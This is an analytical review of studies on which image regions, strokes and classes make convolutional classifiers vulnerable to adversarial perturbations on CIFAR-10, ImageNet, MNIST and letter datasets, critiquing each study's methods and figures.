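In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed only one pixel per image (an L0 size of 1), whereas a patch changes hundreds. They separated the object from the background in 500 CIFAR-10 images, then searched for a single pixel and a new colour that would change the classifier's answer. Their evolutionary search tried many candidate edits, combined the better ones and repeated the process for up to 100 rounds.

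| Network | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| NiN | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| VGG-16 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |

All three are convolutional networks, and in each case the search succeeded about twice as often on the object as on the background. On ImageNet, with 420 images per network, the numbers were smaller, but the object was again easier to attack than the background. Changing one pixel on the object fooled AlexNet on 45 images, VGG-16 on 16 and ResNet-50 on 13, compared with 29, 6 and 4 for one pixel on the background.

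Wang and colleagues neither controlled nor reported the size of the two regions. A larger region has more pixels to try, so it should give more successes even if every pixel is equally weak. If success were proportional to area, objects that filled 66% to 70% of the frame would account for the whole CIFAR-10 gap. This is plausible because the objects in CIFAR-10's tiny photographs often fill most of the frame. If the objects were smaller than the backgrounds, the table would understate how much weaker the object pixels are.

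The search method also gave the larger region an advantage. It began with candidate edits spread over the whole image and cancelled any change outside the permitted region, so a small region started with fewer useful attempts.

Some evidence suggests that this mattered, at least when the attacker could change more pixels. On VGG-16, the search fooled the classifier on 51.4% of images with three background pixels but only 48.2% with five. An attacker with five pixels can do anything that an attacker with three can, so the search must have missed successful changes. Wang and colleagues also ran a separate search for each of the nine possible target classes. If we count an attack as successful when any of those searches worked, the rate with five pixels rises from 48.2% to 66.8% on the background and from 79.0% to 90.6% on the object. That still leaves a gap of about 24 points between the two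 regions, down from about 31.

The table also suggests that weak backgrounds and weak objects tend to occur in the same images. For VGG-16, the object and background rates add up to 59.8%, but a search of the whole image succeeded on only 43.4%. If that search missed few vulnerable images, about 16% of images were vulnerable in both regions, which is nine in ten of those vulnerable in the background. The score gap explains this well, because all regions of an image share the same gap to a given rival class, so an image close to the boundary is easy to attack almost everywhere.

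### Random noise on the object and the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did control for area, but used random noise instead of an attack. They collected outlines of the main object in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, grouped into ten broad classes. They then added noise at seven strengths to either the object or the background of about 5,000 test images and measured the accuracy of many networks.

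A raw difference in accuracy would be misleading, because a network that barely notices any noise has little room for one. They therefore divided the difference by the largest one possible at that network's average accuracy:

relative foreground sensitivity = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 × min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

Here *a*_bg and *a*_fg are the accuracies with noise on the background and on the object, and *ā* is their average. The score ranges from −1 to 1. If a network is right 80% of the time with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, its score is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

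On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. In the main experiment, each pixel received noise of the same typical strength, so a larger region received more noise in total. Moayeri and colleagues found similar results when the noise in both regions had the same L2 norm, so area alone does not explain why the object is more sensitive.

In pictures of ships, however, several networks were often more sensitive to the background than to the object; they seem to rely on water and coastlines there. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest scores of any group, so noise on the background mattered relatively more for them than for ordinary ResNets.

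Random noise is a poor test of how easily a region can be attacked, because a region can withstand a lot of noise and still contain one direction in which a tiny change causes an error. Backgrounds chosen to cause errors fooled classifiers on 87.5% of images in *Noise or Signal* (2020). Like the result for the best patch location, this is a worst case, and changing the background alters the image far more than a small perturbation does.

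### Maps of sensitive pixels

*Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Shu and Zhu, 2019) scored every pixel in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images for sensitivity instead of comparing two regions, using single pixels and squares of 3, 5 and 7 pixels on a side. The sensitive areas were mainly on or around the object, and the edges of the image were less sensitive. Altering only the highest-scoring pixel changed the network's answer for an 8 and for a photograph of a truck.

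However, the score doesn't measure the regional cost. For a single pixel of a grey image, it reduces to

*s*_c² / Σ *P*_y *s*_y², summed over all classes *y*

where *P*_y is the network's probability for class *y*, *s*_y is the rate at which log *P*_y changes with the pixel, and *c* is the class the network chose. If one pixel has ten times as much effect as another on every class, the factor of ten cancels and both get the same score. With only two classes, every pixel that has any effect at all would get the same score, (1 − *P*_c)/*P*_c. Shu and Zhu wanted this property so that they could compare changes to pixels with changes to the network's own weights, which have different scales. But the L2 cost of a region depends on exactly the factor that cancels.

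There are also few examples, and no averages over a test set. The two images that show the sensitive areas at several scales were already misclassified (a dog as a bird and a 1 as a 7).

A region that matters for recognising an image might not be the one that an attack changes most. *Spatially Correlated Patterns in Adversarial Images* (Chattopadhyay, Yip and colleagues, 2020) compared a "region of importance", defined from a map of the areas that contributed most to the correct answer, with a "region of attack", the pixels that an attack altered beyond a chosen threshold. The similarity score, which equals 1 for identical images, averaged about 0.2 for pairs of MNIST and clothing classes, and 0.3 for cats and dogs.

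The low scores suggest that the regions differ, but the choice of attack makes the region of attack hard to interpret. The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The size of the move is the same whether the gradient is large or small. The exceptions are mainly pixels whose gradient is exactly zero or that reach the end of their range. The region of attack therefore may not be where an attack requires the least change.

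Chattopadhyay and colleagues also blanked out the pixels in the region of attack but outside the region of importance, then attacked the images again. If those pixels were the main weakness, the second attack should have done less damage. For microscope images of cells with and without malaria parasites, accuracy under attack rose from about 6% to 46% for one class and from 8% to 45% for the other. For cats it stayed at 3.5%, and for dogs it fell from 7.4% to 2.7%, so the attack on the animal photographs could still succeed by changing other pixels.

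The MNIST results are too noisy to show much. The first attack left accuracy above 90%, so there was little damage to prevent. Accuracy on zeros with blanked pixels was even higher under an attack (100%) than without one (93.75%). The accuracies for digits are nearly all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test used only 32 images.

### Attacks confined to a mask

Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020) found in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* that confining an attack to one region of an image often made its perturbation smaller, although this restriction can't lower the size of the smallest perturbation that could fool the classifier.

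They began with ImageNet photographs that they had altered using one convolutional network and that also fooled a second one. For each of six such pairs of networks, they had 2,000 examples. They then repeated the attack with a mask that allowed changes only in a central square, in a frame around the edge or at randomly chosen pixels. For the smallest masks, with about 17% of the pixels, these were the average L2 sizes for three of the pairs:

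| Network attacked → second network fooled | Whole image | Centre | Frame | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → VGG-16 | 7.35 | 6.55 | 9.86 | 8.11 |
| VGG-16 → AlexNet | 6.91 | 4.01 | 6.07 | 5.20 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 3.76 | 2.79 | 4.32 | 3.81 |

In all six pairs, the average was lower for the central square than for the whole image. The average L-infinity size rose, but 43% of the masked perturbations were still smaller by that measure than the unmasked perturbation for the same image, so many of the unmasked perturbations were not minimal.

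The attack's design explains part of this. At each step, it moved every permitted pixel by about 1/255, regardless of the pixel's influence. On a linear classifier with score gap *g* and *d* pixels, this kind of attack has an L2 size of *g*√*d* / ‖*w*‖₁. Confined to a region *S* with *m* pixels, its size is *g*√*m* / ‖*w*_S‖₁, which is smaller if the region holds more than √(*m*/*d*) of the absolute gradient. A central square with 16% of the pixels therefore appears easier to attack than the whole image if it holds more than 40% of the absolute gradient. The true L2 minimum would change pixels with little influence less than the others.

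But wasted effort on unimportant pixels can't explain the results for random pixels. Using a random 17% of the pixels should make the L2 size about 2.4 times as large, by the usual factor of √(*d*/*m*). In the six pairs, it was only 0.7 to 1.2 times as large. One likely reason is that the steps were coarse, because a single step across the whole image already has an L2 size of about 1.55. Another is that the masked averages include only the roughly 76% of examples that still fooled the second network, and these were probably the easier ones.

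Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that masked attacks could undermine existing defences, including those with a mathematical guarantee. These attacks might well expose weaknesses in a defence that researchers had tested only with inefficient attacks on the whole image. But a correct guarantee already covers every perturbation up to the stated size, including those confined to one region.

The comparison between masks is more useful because the central square, the frame and the random set had almost the same number of pixels. For the smallest masks, the centre had the lowest average L2 size and the frame the highest in all six pairs. The frame's average was 1.35 to 1.9 times the centre's. When the masks covered 45% of the pixels, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.4. These figures come from three convolutional networks and ordinary photographs, so they could reflect the position of the objects,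 the extra influence of central pixels, or both.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, repeated the masking experiment on InceptionV3, another convolutional network, with 50 photographs and central regions of different sizes. When they cut the region to a quarter of the image, the success rate of projected gradient descent fell from 100% to 36%. The success rate of a second attack, which searches for a small L2 change, fell only from 82% to 72%.

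The average change per pixel dropped by 70% for the first attack and 60% for the second, which Reddy and Gujral present as making the changes harder to notice. But they averaged over the whole image, including the three quarters outside the mask, which the attacks could not change. If the pixels inside the mask had changed by the same amount as before, the average would have dropped by 75%. It dropped by less, so those pixels changed about 19% more than before in the first attack and 58% more in the second.

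## Which strokes and gaps matter in a digit

According to the shape explanation, a region is easy to attack if a small edit there adds or removes the stroke or gap that separates the digit from a similar one. The best evidence comes from an adversarially trained network that only tells 1 from 7. The explanation is much harder to demonstrate in ordinary networks and in networks that recognise all ten digits.

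### Where two digits differ

Four pairs of digits illustrate what the explanation predicts:

| Pair | What separates them | Edit that turns one into the other |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9 | The gap at the top of the 4 | Draw a line across the gap |
| 1 and 7 | The horizontal bar of the 7 | Erase the bar, or add one to the 1 |
| 3 and 8 | The two openings on the left of the 3 | Close both openings |
| 5 and 6 | The gap at the lower left of the 5 | Draw a short stroke down the gap |

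One line turns a 4 into a 9, but a 3 needs two strokes to become an 8, one for each opening on its left side. If an attacker could close only the upper opening, the result would be closer to a 9. The explanation based on digit shape therefore predicts where a local attack will succeed, which wrong answer it will produce, and whether the attacker has to add or remove ink. For example, an attacker has to add ink to the gap in a 4 but remove it from the bar of a 7.

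For one very simple classifier, the shape explanation is exactly right. Suppose a classifier compares each image with the average 1 and the average 7, *μ*₁ and *μ*₇, and picks the closer one. If each class score is minus half the squared distance to the average, the score gap for a 7 is

*x* · (*μ*₇ − *μ*₁) + a constant.

The gradient at each pixel is then the difference in average ink between the two classes. Suppose the bar covers 12 pixels that average 0.8 ink in 7s and 0 in 1s, while 12 pixels of the vertical stroke average 0.8 in 7s and 0.7 in 1s. The gradient is 0.8 in the bar and 0.1 in the stroke, so an attack on the stroke needs a perturbation eight times as large.

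A neural network can use any pattern that differs between the classes in its training data, including patterns nobody would call a stroke, so it doesn't have to weigh pixels this way.

### Adding the missing stroke

Dhurandhar and colleagues found strokes whose absence keeps a digit in its class. Their search for the added ink *δ* minimises a sum of four terms:

*c* · (lead of the original class) + 0.1 · ‖*δ*‖₁ + ‖*δ*‖₂² + *γ* · ‖(*x* + *δ*) − AE(*x* + *δ*)‖₂²

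The first term pushes the network towards a different answer. The next two limit how much ink is added and how many pixels it covers. The last term is the optional penalty on unrealistic digits. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, then rebuilds it. Its training makes it better at rebuilding realistic digits than other images.

Besides the 4 that becomes a 9, the examples include a 7 that becomes a 9, a 1 that gains a loop and becomes a 6, and a 0 that becomes an 8. Every addition changed the network's answer, but this doesn't show that the network relies on strokes, because the search looks for additions that change the answer.

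Some of the examples also fit the shape explanation poorly. The search can't erase anything, so the 3 that becomes a 5 still has the upper right curve that a normal 5 lacks, and a 6 that becomes a 4 after gaining a few pixels still has its closed loop. A person might not accept either as the new digit. Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts to judge their explanations of business invoices but did not ask anyone to read the altered digits.

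Some of the added ink is also due to the autoencoder itself, not the classifier. When the 0 became an 8, the autoencoder put extra pixels in the bottom loop, which made the two holes more similar in size and the 8 easier for a person to recognise.

A reverse search looks for the smallest part of the original ink that gives the same answer when the rest of the image is blank. For one image of a 2, a small piece of the tail was enough. With the autoencoder on, the search kept a thicker tail and more of the curve, but the classifier was no more confident. Few people would call a piece of tail a 2, so the classifier seems to need less of the digit's shape than a person does.

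The search finds only one attack per image, so the added strokes don't show that other regions are harder to attack than the gaps. To test the shape explanation, we need to compare attacks on the gap or the bar with attacks on the rest of the digit.

### A separate limit for every pixel

Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, made this comparison with a proof instead of an attack. They gave each pixel *i* its own limit *ε*ᵢ and looked for the largest limits at which the network's answer provably stays the same, even if every pixel changes at once. The images within these limits would form a rectangle around the original if there were two pixels, and form a 784-dimensional box, whose width can differ in every dimension, when there are 784. They maximise the volume of this box, which is proportional to the product of all the limits.

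Liu and colleagues follow the box through the network one layer at a time and calculate the lowest and highest value each neuron can receive. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, its output can be described exactly. If the input can have either sign, they enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines. For an input between −1 and 3, for example, both lines have slope 3/4, and the upper one is 0.75 above the lower one. They also calculate each range by a simpler method and keep the tighter result.

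At the last layer, the proof gives the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for each rival. If the correct class's lowest score is above every rival's highest score, every image in the box is classified correctly. A program adjusts the 784 limits to enlarge the box, then shrinks the whole box by 1% at a time until this guarantee holds.

The true limits may be larger, partly because the proof compares the correct class's lowest score with a rival's highest score, and these may come from different images. Liu and colleagues could draw the true boundaries for two-dimensional artificial data, and there the boxes came reasonably close to them. The proof is looser for deeper networks and larger boxes. It also covers impossible changes, such as removing ink from a blank pixel.

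For a linear classifier with two classes, there is a formula for the limits. The box is harmless if Σ |*w*ᵢ|*ε*ᵢ is less than the score gap *g*, and its volume is largest when each of the *d* pixels uses up an equal share of the gap:

*ε*ᵢ = *g* / (*d* |*w*ᵢ|)

If two pixels have weights 1 and 4 and the score gap is 8, a single limit for both pixels would be 8/(1 + 4), or 1.6. The separate limits are 4 and 1, so the box is wider for the first pixel and narrower for the second.

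A bounding map shows these limits as an image, with one value per pixel. In the linear case, the limits are small where the gradient is large. Each limit is smaller than the change needed to attack that pixel alone, because it leaves room for the other pixels to change as well. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who can change only the second pixel needs a change of 8/4, or 2, which is twice its limit. In a digit image with 784 pixels, a single-pixel attack would need a change of 784 times the limit. For a region of *m* pixels in an image of *d* pixels, the L-infinity size of the change needed is *d*/*m* times the harmonic mean of the limits in the region. Neural networks have no such exact conversion, so a bounding map can suggest which regions are weak but can't show how large a change each would need.

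### The bar of the 7

Liu and colleagues trained two networks to tell 1 from 7, one of them adversarially. Each network was fully connected, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They then drew bounding maps for an image of each digit.

In the adversarially trained network, the limits were smaller in the upper middle of the image, where a 7 has its bar and a 1 has nothing, than along the vertical stroke that both digits share. The nearest-average classifier would produce the same pattern. The presence of ink can't explain it, because a 7 has ink in both places.

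The ordinary network's maps were noisy and showed hardly any trace of the digit, perhaps because its decision boundary tilts in directions that don't match any visible stroke. So in this test, the shape explanation holds for only one kind of training. Both networks can tell a 1 from a 7, so a network can do the task without being especially sensitive to the bar.

Liu and colleagues report the same contrast in further examples, including networks that tell 3 from 8 and 1 from 2. They show individual maps but do not measure how often the smallest limits fall on the distinguishing stroke. Two-class tasks are also unusually favourable to the shape explanation. The vertical stroke, which doesn't help to separate a 1 from a 7, could help to separate a 1 from a 0, so a network for all ten digits may also be sensitive there.

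Dia, Karaletsos and colleagues (2021), in *Localized Uncertainty Attacks*, use the same pair to illustrate an attack on selected regions. They mark part of a 7 and explain that a classifier may read the digit as a 1 if an attacker turns that part grey. Most people would find this plausible, since a 7 without its bar looks like a 1. But they report no test of the example, so it is evidence about how people tell the digits apart, not about how any network does.

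Dia and colleagues measured their attack on MNIST as a whole. A second network learned to select pixels where the classifier was uncertain, and the attack changed only those pixels. The accuracy of an undefended classifier fell from 98.9% to 0%, but only to 41% when the attack used randomly selected pixels. This suggests that the choice of pixels matters, but the learned selections covered about 75% of the image, far more than any one stroke. The paper doesn't report how many pixels the random selections contained, so a difference in the number of pixels may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

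### How uneven the limits are

Liu and colleagues also calculated limits for networks that recognise all ten digits. They compared the largest single limit that works for every pixel with the geometric mean of the limits set separately for each pixel, averaging both over the test images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the limits would be half as large on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Neurons in each of three layers | Training | Single limit | Separate limits (geometric mean) | Ratio |
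|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
| 100 | Adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| 300 | Ordinary | 0.0309 | 0.0350 | 1.13 |
| 300 | Adversarial | 0.0507 | 0.1404 | 2.77 |
| 500 | Ordinary | 0.0319 | 0.0360 | 1.13 |
| 500 | Adversarial | 0.0436 | 0.1167 | 2.68 |

In a two-class linear classifier, this ratio is the ordinary mean of the absolute weights divided by their geometric mean. It equals 1 if all pixels have equally large weights and rises as the weights become more uneven. The table therefore suggests that sensitivity varies much more from pixel to pixel after adversarial training. For one test digit, some pixels had limits as high as 0.4, four times the largest change in the training attacks. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks tend to rely on fewer pixels and ignore irrelevant ones.

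However, the ignored pixels could be just the blank margin. A linear classifier with weights of 1 throughout the central 20 by 20 pixels and 0.04 everywhere else would have a ratio of about 2.6, which is typical of the adversarially trained networks. Yet this classifier would treat every stroke and gap in the centre alike. The shape explanation predicts a high ratio, but a high ratio alone doesn't show that the network is sensitive to particular strokes.

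### Nearly the same map for every digit

Liu and colleagues found that the maps of weak regions were similar across test images, which suggests that these regions are not just the strokes and gaps that distinguish each digit. If they were, a 4 and a 1 should have quite different maps. They compared every pair of maps using cosine similarity, which equals 1 when one map is a constant multiple of the other. In the networks with 300 neurons per layer, the mean was 0.977 after ordinary training and 0.996 after adversarial training. For comparison, two lists of 784 random numbers between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75.

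Much of the pattern therefore seems to come from the network rather than the particular digit. If we rescale one map to match another as closely as possible, a cosine of 0.996 leaves a difference of about 8% of the map's length, and 0.977 leaves about 21%. Liu and colleagues suggest using the shared pattern to measure how robust each pixel is, whatever the image shows.

The random baseline may make the maps look more alike than they are, especially for ordinary networks. Cosine similarity is high whenever both maps are fairly even, wherever their peaks are. If the random numbers ranged from 0.5 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, two unrelated lists would score about 0.96. Shuffling the pixels within each map would give a better baseline.

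Cosine similarity also gives most weight to the largest limits, which belong to the least sensitive pixels. Suppose half the pixels have a limit of 0.4 and the other half 0.05. Doubling the limits in a 7 by 7 block of the sensitive half would make that block much harder to attack, but the old and new maps would still have a cosine of 0.999. So two digits whose maps have a cosine of 0.996 could still have different weak strokes, although the result rules out large differences in where the network is most tolerant.

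Some pairs of maps were much less alike than average. In the ordinary network with 100 neurons per layer, the least similar pair had a cosine of only 0.23. Adversarial training also did not always make the maps more alike on average. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, the mean cosine fell slightly, from 0.981 to 0.975.

All these limits come from small, fully connected networks. A pixel's limit can be small because the network is sensitive to that pixel or because the proof underestimates how much the pixel can safely change. *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) later combined the search for a separate limit for each pixel with a more accurate program for checking the limits.

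### Central squares and corner squares

Regions also differ when the proof doesn't start from a particular digit. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) considers every possible image that a network assigns to a class, including images that don't look like anything. For a square of pixels, it calculates the largest lead over the other classes that changes inside the square can overturn. A higher figure means the network is more vulnerable to changes in that square. The results are percentages of the largest lead any image can have, averaged over pairs of classes.

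In a small adversarially trained MNIST network, changes to a 9 by 9 square near the centre could overturn leads of up to 93% of the maximum, compared with at most 8% for a square of the same size in the corner. Blackening the square, which removes any ink inside it, gave figures of 72% and 4%. The difference was also large in a convolutional network without adversarial training, where blackening a 5 by 5 square could overturn leads of at most 19% near the centre and 2% in the corner.

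These differences must come from the network itself, since the squares are equal in size and the calculation covers all images rather than a particular one. This fits the finding that bounding maps are similar across digits. Training could produce such a pattern because most digits differ from one another in the centre, while the corners are blank in nearly all of them. This would be a weaker form of the shape explanation, in which a network learns where digits usually differ and is sensitive there whatever the image shows.

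The same work divided the image into 4 by 4 squares and tested them on images that another convolutional network classifies as 0. The central squares were the weakest. The centre of a handwritten 0 is blank, and adding ink there could turn it into an 8 or some other digit. But the calculation isn't limited to images that look like zeros, so the weakest images may not have a blank centre.

Altering some squares in the background could also change the network's answer when any wrong class counted as a success. A missing or extra stroke can't easily explain this, because digits rarely have strokes there. The network may have learned little about ink in those places, or the image may already have been close to a decision boundary.

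### What people see in a perturbation

People can find digit shapes in perturbations that look like noise. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) describes small perturbations of MNIST digits along the gradient that made little sense to the eye, even at ten times their original contrast. But when the perturbations were ten times as large, the altered digits had visibly different shapes. A 2 lost its bottom right corner and looked like a 7, a 3 came to look more like an 8, and a 6 lost one part and gained another to become a 5.

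For a given image, the short and long perturbations point in the same direction, so the short ones already contained these strokes very faintly. A perturbation that looks like noise can therefore still partly reflect shape. But these were the most striking digits in a small sample, and people are good at finding familiar shapes.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) tested whether people can see what a perturbation does when it is not exaggerated. A small convolutional network had misclassified 100 altered digits, which 200 people each viewed one at a time. For each image, they chose which of the other nine digits the network had mistaken it for. The study found that people can anticipate the network's mistakes. Because people still read the original digit, earlier researchers had concluded that such perturbations are imperceptible.

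This suggests that at least some of the changed pixels resemble parts of the target digit. However, the task asked people to guess a wrong answer, so the result doesn't show that they would notice the resemblance on their own. They might also have guessed correctly without using the changed pixels. Someone who sees a 4 and has to name a different digit might well choose 9, and would often be right if the network tended to confuse the same pairs of digits.

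## Why some classes are cheaper to reach than others

The class that is easiest to reach can differ from one region of a digit to another. A map of the digit's weak regions therefore combines nine maps, one for each digit it could become, by taking the smallest change needed at each point. If the classifier had no class for 9, the top opening of a 4 might be no weaker than the rest of the digit. A digit with several close neighbours can have several weak spots, and their locations depend on which digits those neighbours are.

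However, closeness can depend on direction. One digit can be cheap to turn into another even when the reverse is expensive.

### Every digit into every other

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to make LeNet, a small convolutional network, misclassify thousands of MNIST digits as each of the other nine while changing as few pixels as possible.

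Their main attack only adds ink. At each step, it calculates how adding ink to each pixel would affect the ten class scores. For every pair of pixels, it works out *α*, the pair's combined effect on the target digit's score, and *β*, its combined effect on the total of the other nine scores. Among pairs with a positive *α* and a negative *β*, it picks the one with the largest *α* × |*β*| and sets both pixels to full ink. It repeats this until the network classifies the image as the target digit or the attack has changed 112 pixels, about 14% of the image.

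The attack uses pairs of pixels because very few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from the paper, one pixel has effects of 5 and 0.1, and another has effects of −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, with combined effects of 4.5 and −5.9.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 digits, which gave 270,000 combinations of image and target. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of them. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The search never undoes an earlier step, so smaller changes might also have worked. People named the original digit 90% of the time when fewer than about 112 pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits.

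Some digits were much easier to attack than others:

| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| As the source class | 1, 7, 9 | 0, 2, 8 |
| As the target class | 0, 8, 9 | 1, 7 |

The digit 1 was the hardest target. It had the lowest success rate and needed the most changed pixels, yet a 1 was easy to turn into another digit. Other digits were easy to turn into a 0 or an 8, though images of 0 and 8 were hard to change.

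### Hardness and adversarial distance

An average over successful attacks leaves out the failures, so it can make a difficult pair of digits look easier than it is. Papernot and colleagues therefore defined the hardness of turning source class *s* into target class *t* as

*H*(*s*, *t*) = ∫ *ε*(*s*, *t*, *τ*) d*τ*

Here *τ* is the attack's success rate and *ε* is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They ran the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3% to 38.3%, and estimated the area under the resulting curve.

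Suppose an attack run at three limits has success rates of 20%, 60% and 100%, with 2%, 3% and 4% of the pixels changed. The hardness is 0.4 × 2.5% + 0.4 × 3.5%, or 2.4%. For a more difficult pair, the success rates might be 10%, 40% and 90%, with 3%, 5% and 8% of the pixels changed, for a hardness of 4.45%. But if the attack on this second pair never got past 40%, its hardness would be only 1.2%, making it look easier than the first pair.

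The measure therefore works only if the highest limit lets nearly every attack succeed. A limit of 38.3% allows 300 changed pixels, which is probably enough. But people read only 71% of the digits correctly once the attack had changed more than about 112 pixels, so the upper part of the curve includes many images that are no longer clear adversarial examples.

Hardness requires thousands of attacks. Papernot and colleagues also wanted to predict it for a single image in advance, and for this they defined the adversarial distance:

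*A*(*X*, *t*) = 1 − (number of helpful pixels) / (number of pixels)

A pixel is helpful if adding ink to it would raise the score of target *t* and lower the total of the other scores. The distance is the fraction of pixels that are not helpful, so if 150 of the 784 pixels help, it is about 0.81. In practice, the calculation counted pairs of pixels, as in the attack. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances varied across pairs of digits in much the same way as the hardness values.

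The adversarial distance reflects how many pixels an attacker could usefully change at the start, but not how much each change achieves. For example, suppose a linear classifier has a score gap of 10. If ten pixels can each lower the gap by 1, changing those ten is enough, and the adversarial distance is 0.99. If 200 pixels can each lower it by only 0.05, the attacker has to change all 200, yet the adversarial distance is lower, at 0.74. The measure can therefore make a target with many slightly weak pixels look easier to reach than one with a few very weak pixels, even when the second takes fewer changes.

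### Is a 1 hard to make because the attack cannot erase?

The results for 0, 1, 7 and 8 might reflect how much ink each digit contains. A 1 or a 7 usually has less ink than a 0 or an 8, so 0 and 8 should be easier to make than 1 and 7 when an attack can only add ink. Added ink can close the gaps in a digit, but it can't remove the loop of a 0. This explanation is inferred from the pattern, and Papernot and colleagues did not test it. It also doesn't explain why 9 was easy both to change and to make, which fits better with 9 being close to 4 and 7.

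Letting the attack erase ink would show whether 1 becomes an easy target. Papernot and colleagues tried an attack that only erases ink, which succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts and changed 3.62% of the pixels on average, but they don't report success rates for individual targets.

They suggest that erasing works less often because it removes information the network needs to classify the image. A simpler reason may be that there is less to erase. Most pixels in MNIST images are almost blank, and only about 140 pixels in a typical digit have enough ink for an attacker to remove a noticeable amount.

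Other results from the same experiments make the ink explanation less convincing. When Papernot and colleagues removed the limit on changed pixels and attacked one example of each digit, adding ink alone was enough for all 90 pairs of source and target digits. The network classified a 0 as a 1 even though the whole loop remained. On a blank image, the attack produced recognisable versions of 0, 2, 3 and 5, but not of 1. Making a 1 on a blank image requires no erasing, so the network may not rely mainly on the vertical stroke to recognise a 1.

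They also tracked the class probabilities during each attack. Harder pairs needed more changed pixels to leave the source class, but then about the same number to reach the target. If leftover ink were the main obstacle to making a 1, the extra changes would probably come at the end. Papernot and colleagues link the difference to the network being more confident about some source classes. Confidence alone can't explain why 1 is the hardest target, because the network is equally confident about a given 0 whether the attacker wants a 1 or an 8. Perhaps few pixels both raise the score for 1 and lower the scores for other digits, so an attack aimed at 1 makes slow progress from the start.

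The size of the change needed still varies between pairs of digits when the attacker can remove ink as well as add it. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, Burkard and Lagesse (2019) chose one representative image of each digit and searched for the smallest L2 change that would turn it into each other digit. Averaged over 100 separately trained LeNets, the easiest pair needed a change of 1.21 and the hardest needed 3.84. When they varied the network's design and training, the hardest pair always needed between 2.5 and 4.8 times as large a change as the easiest. These figures don't show whether 1 is still the hardest target.

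### The same pair in opposite directions

The two directions also differ for letters. In *Toward Defensive Letter Design*, Kataoka, Kimura and Uchida (2023) attacked about 28,700 images of capital letters in many fonts. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 95.7% test accuracy. At each step, the attack moved every pixel up or down by 1% of its full range, following the sign of the gradient, and it stopped when the classifier's answer changed. An attack that takes 17 steps therefore changes no pixel by more than 17% of the range.

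The attack was untargeted, so the results show which wrong letter each image reached first. The confusions were roughly symmetrical overall, but some pairs were far from it:

| Letters | Images changed in this direction | Images changed in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| E → F | 1,042 | 455 |
| A → R | 591 | 33 |
| H → F | 418 | 20 |
| T → F | 415 | 25 |
| B → E | 383 | 10 |
| L → U | 337 | 16 |

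Kataoka and colleagues explain that nearest neighbours aren't always mutual. The class nearest to A may be R, while R's nearest is K. A letter such as F can also be the nearest class to several others, although it has only one nearest class itself.

The number of steps can differ too. Turning an E into an F took 14.2 steps on average, but turning an F into an E took 20.6. This can happen even with a linear classifier that has only these two classes. Both directions use the same gradient, but the two letters can have different score gaps. If the gradient has length 2, an E with a gap of 4 is an L2 distance of 2 from the boundary, and an F with a gap of 6 is 3 from it. The letters are therefore 5 apart along the gradient. Moving the boundary towards the E would make the E easier to attack and the F harder by the same amount.

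Similar letters did not always take fewer steps to confuse. Turning an O into a Q took 17.0 steps on average, compared with 11.4 for turning a B into an H. Kataoka and colleagues say that the number of steps varies greatly with an image's position within its class. Letters in decorative fonts, for instance, often needed only a few steps because they were already far from a typical example.

The untargeted attack makes this comparison hard to interpret. The average for B and H includes only Bs that became an H before any other letter, and these may have been unusual. The average for O and Q may include many more ordinary letters. A fairer test would take the same Bs and measure how much each must change to become each of the other letters.

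Letters in ordinary fonts took many steps to attack and were often misclassified as letters that look quite different, such as an A as a G. A typical image may be about equally far from several boundaries, so the nearest one may not belong to the most similar letter. We therefore can't reliably predict an individual image's weak regions just by finding the letter or digit it most resembles.

### Removing a rival

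If rival classes create weak regions, removing a rival should make some images harder to attack. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*. They first trained networks adversarially on six datasets and recorded which class the network predicted after each successful attack. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, attacks often changed the prediction from 6 to 8 or from 8 to 6. In CIFAR-10, they mostly caused animals to be misclassified as other animals and vehicles as other vehicles. As with the letters, these confusions were roughly symmetrical overall.

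The attack made the CIFAR-10 network classify 200 cats as dogs. Tian and colleagues then removed all dogs from the training set and retrained the network. The attack now failed on 119 of the 200 cats, which suggests that dog had been the only wrong class it could reach for most of them. The other 81 may also have been close to another wrong class. However, retraining also changed the network's weights, and having one class fewer made its task easier. Removing an unrelated class instead, such as trucks, would show how much of the improvement came from these changes.

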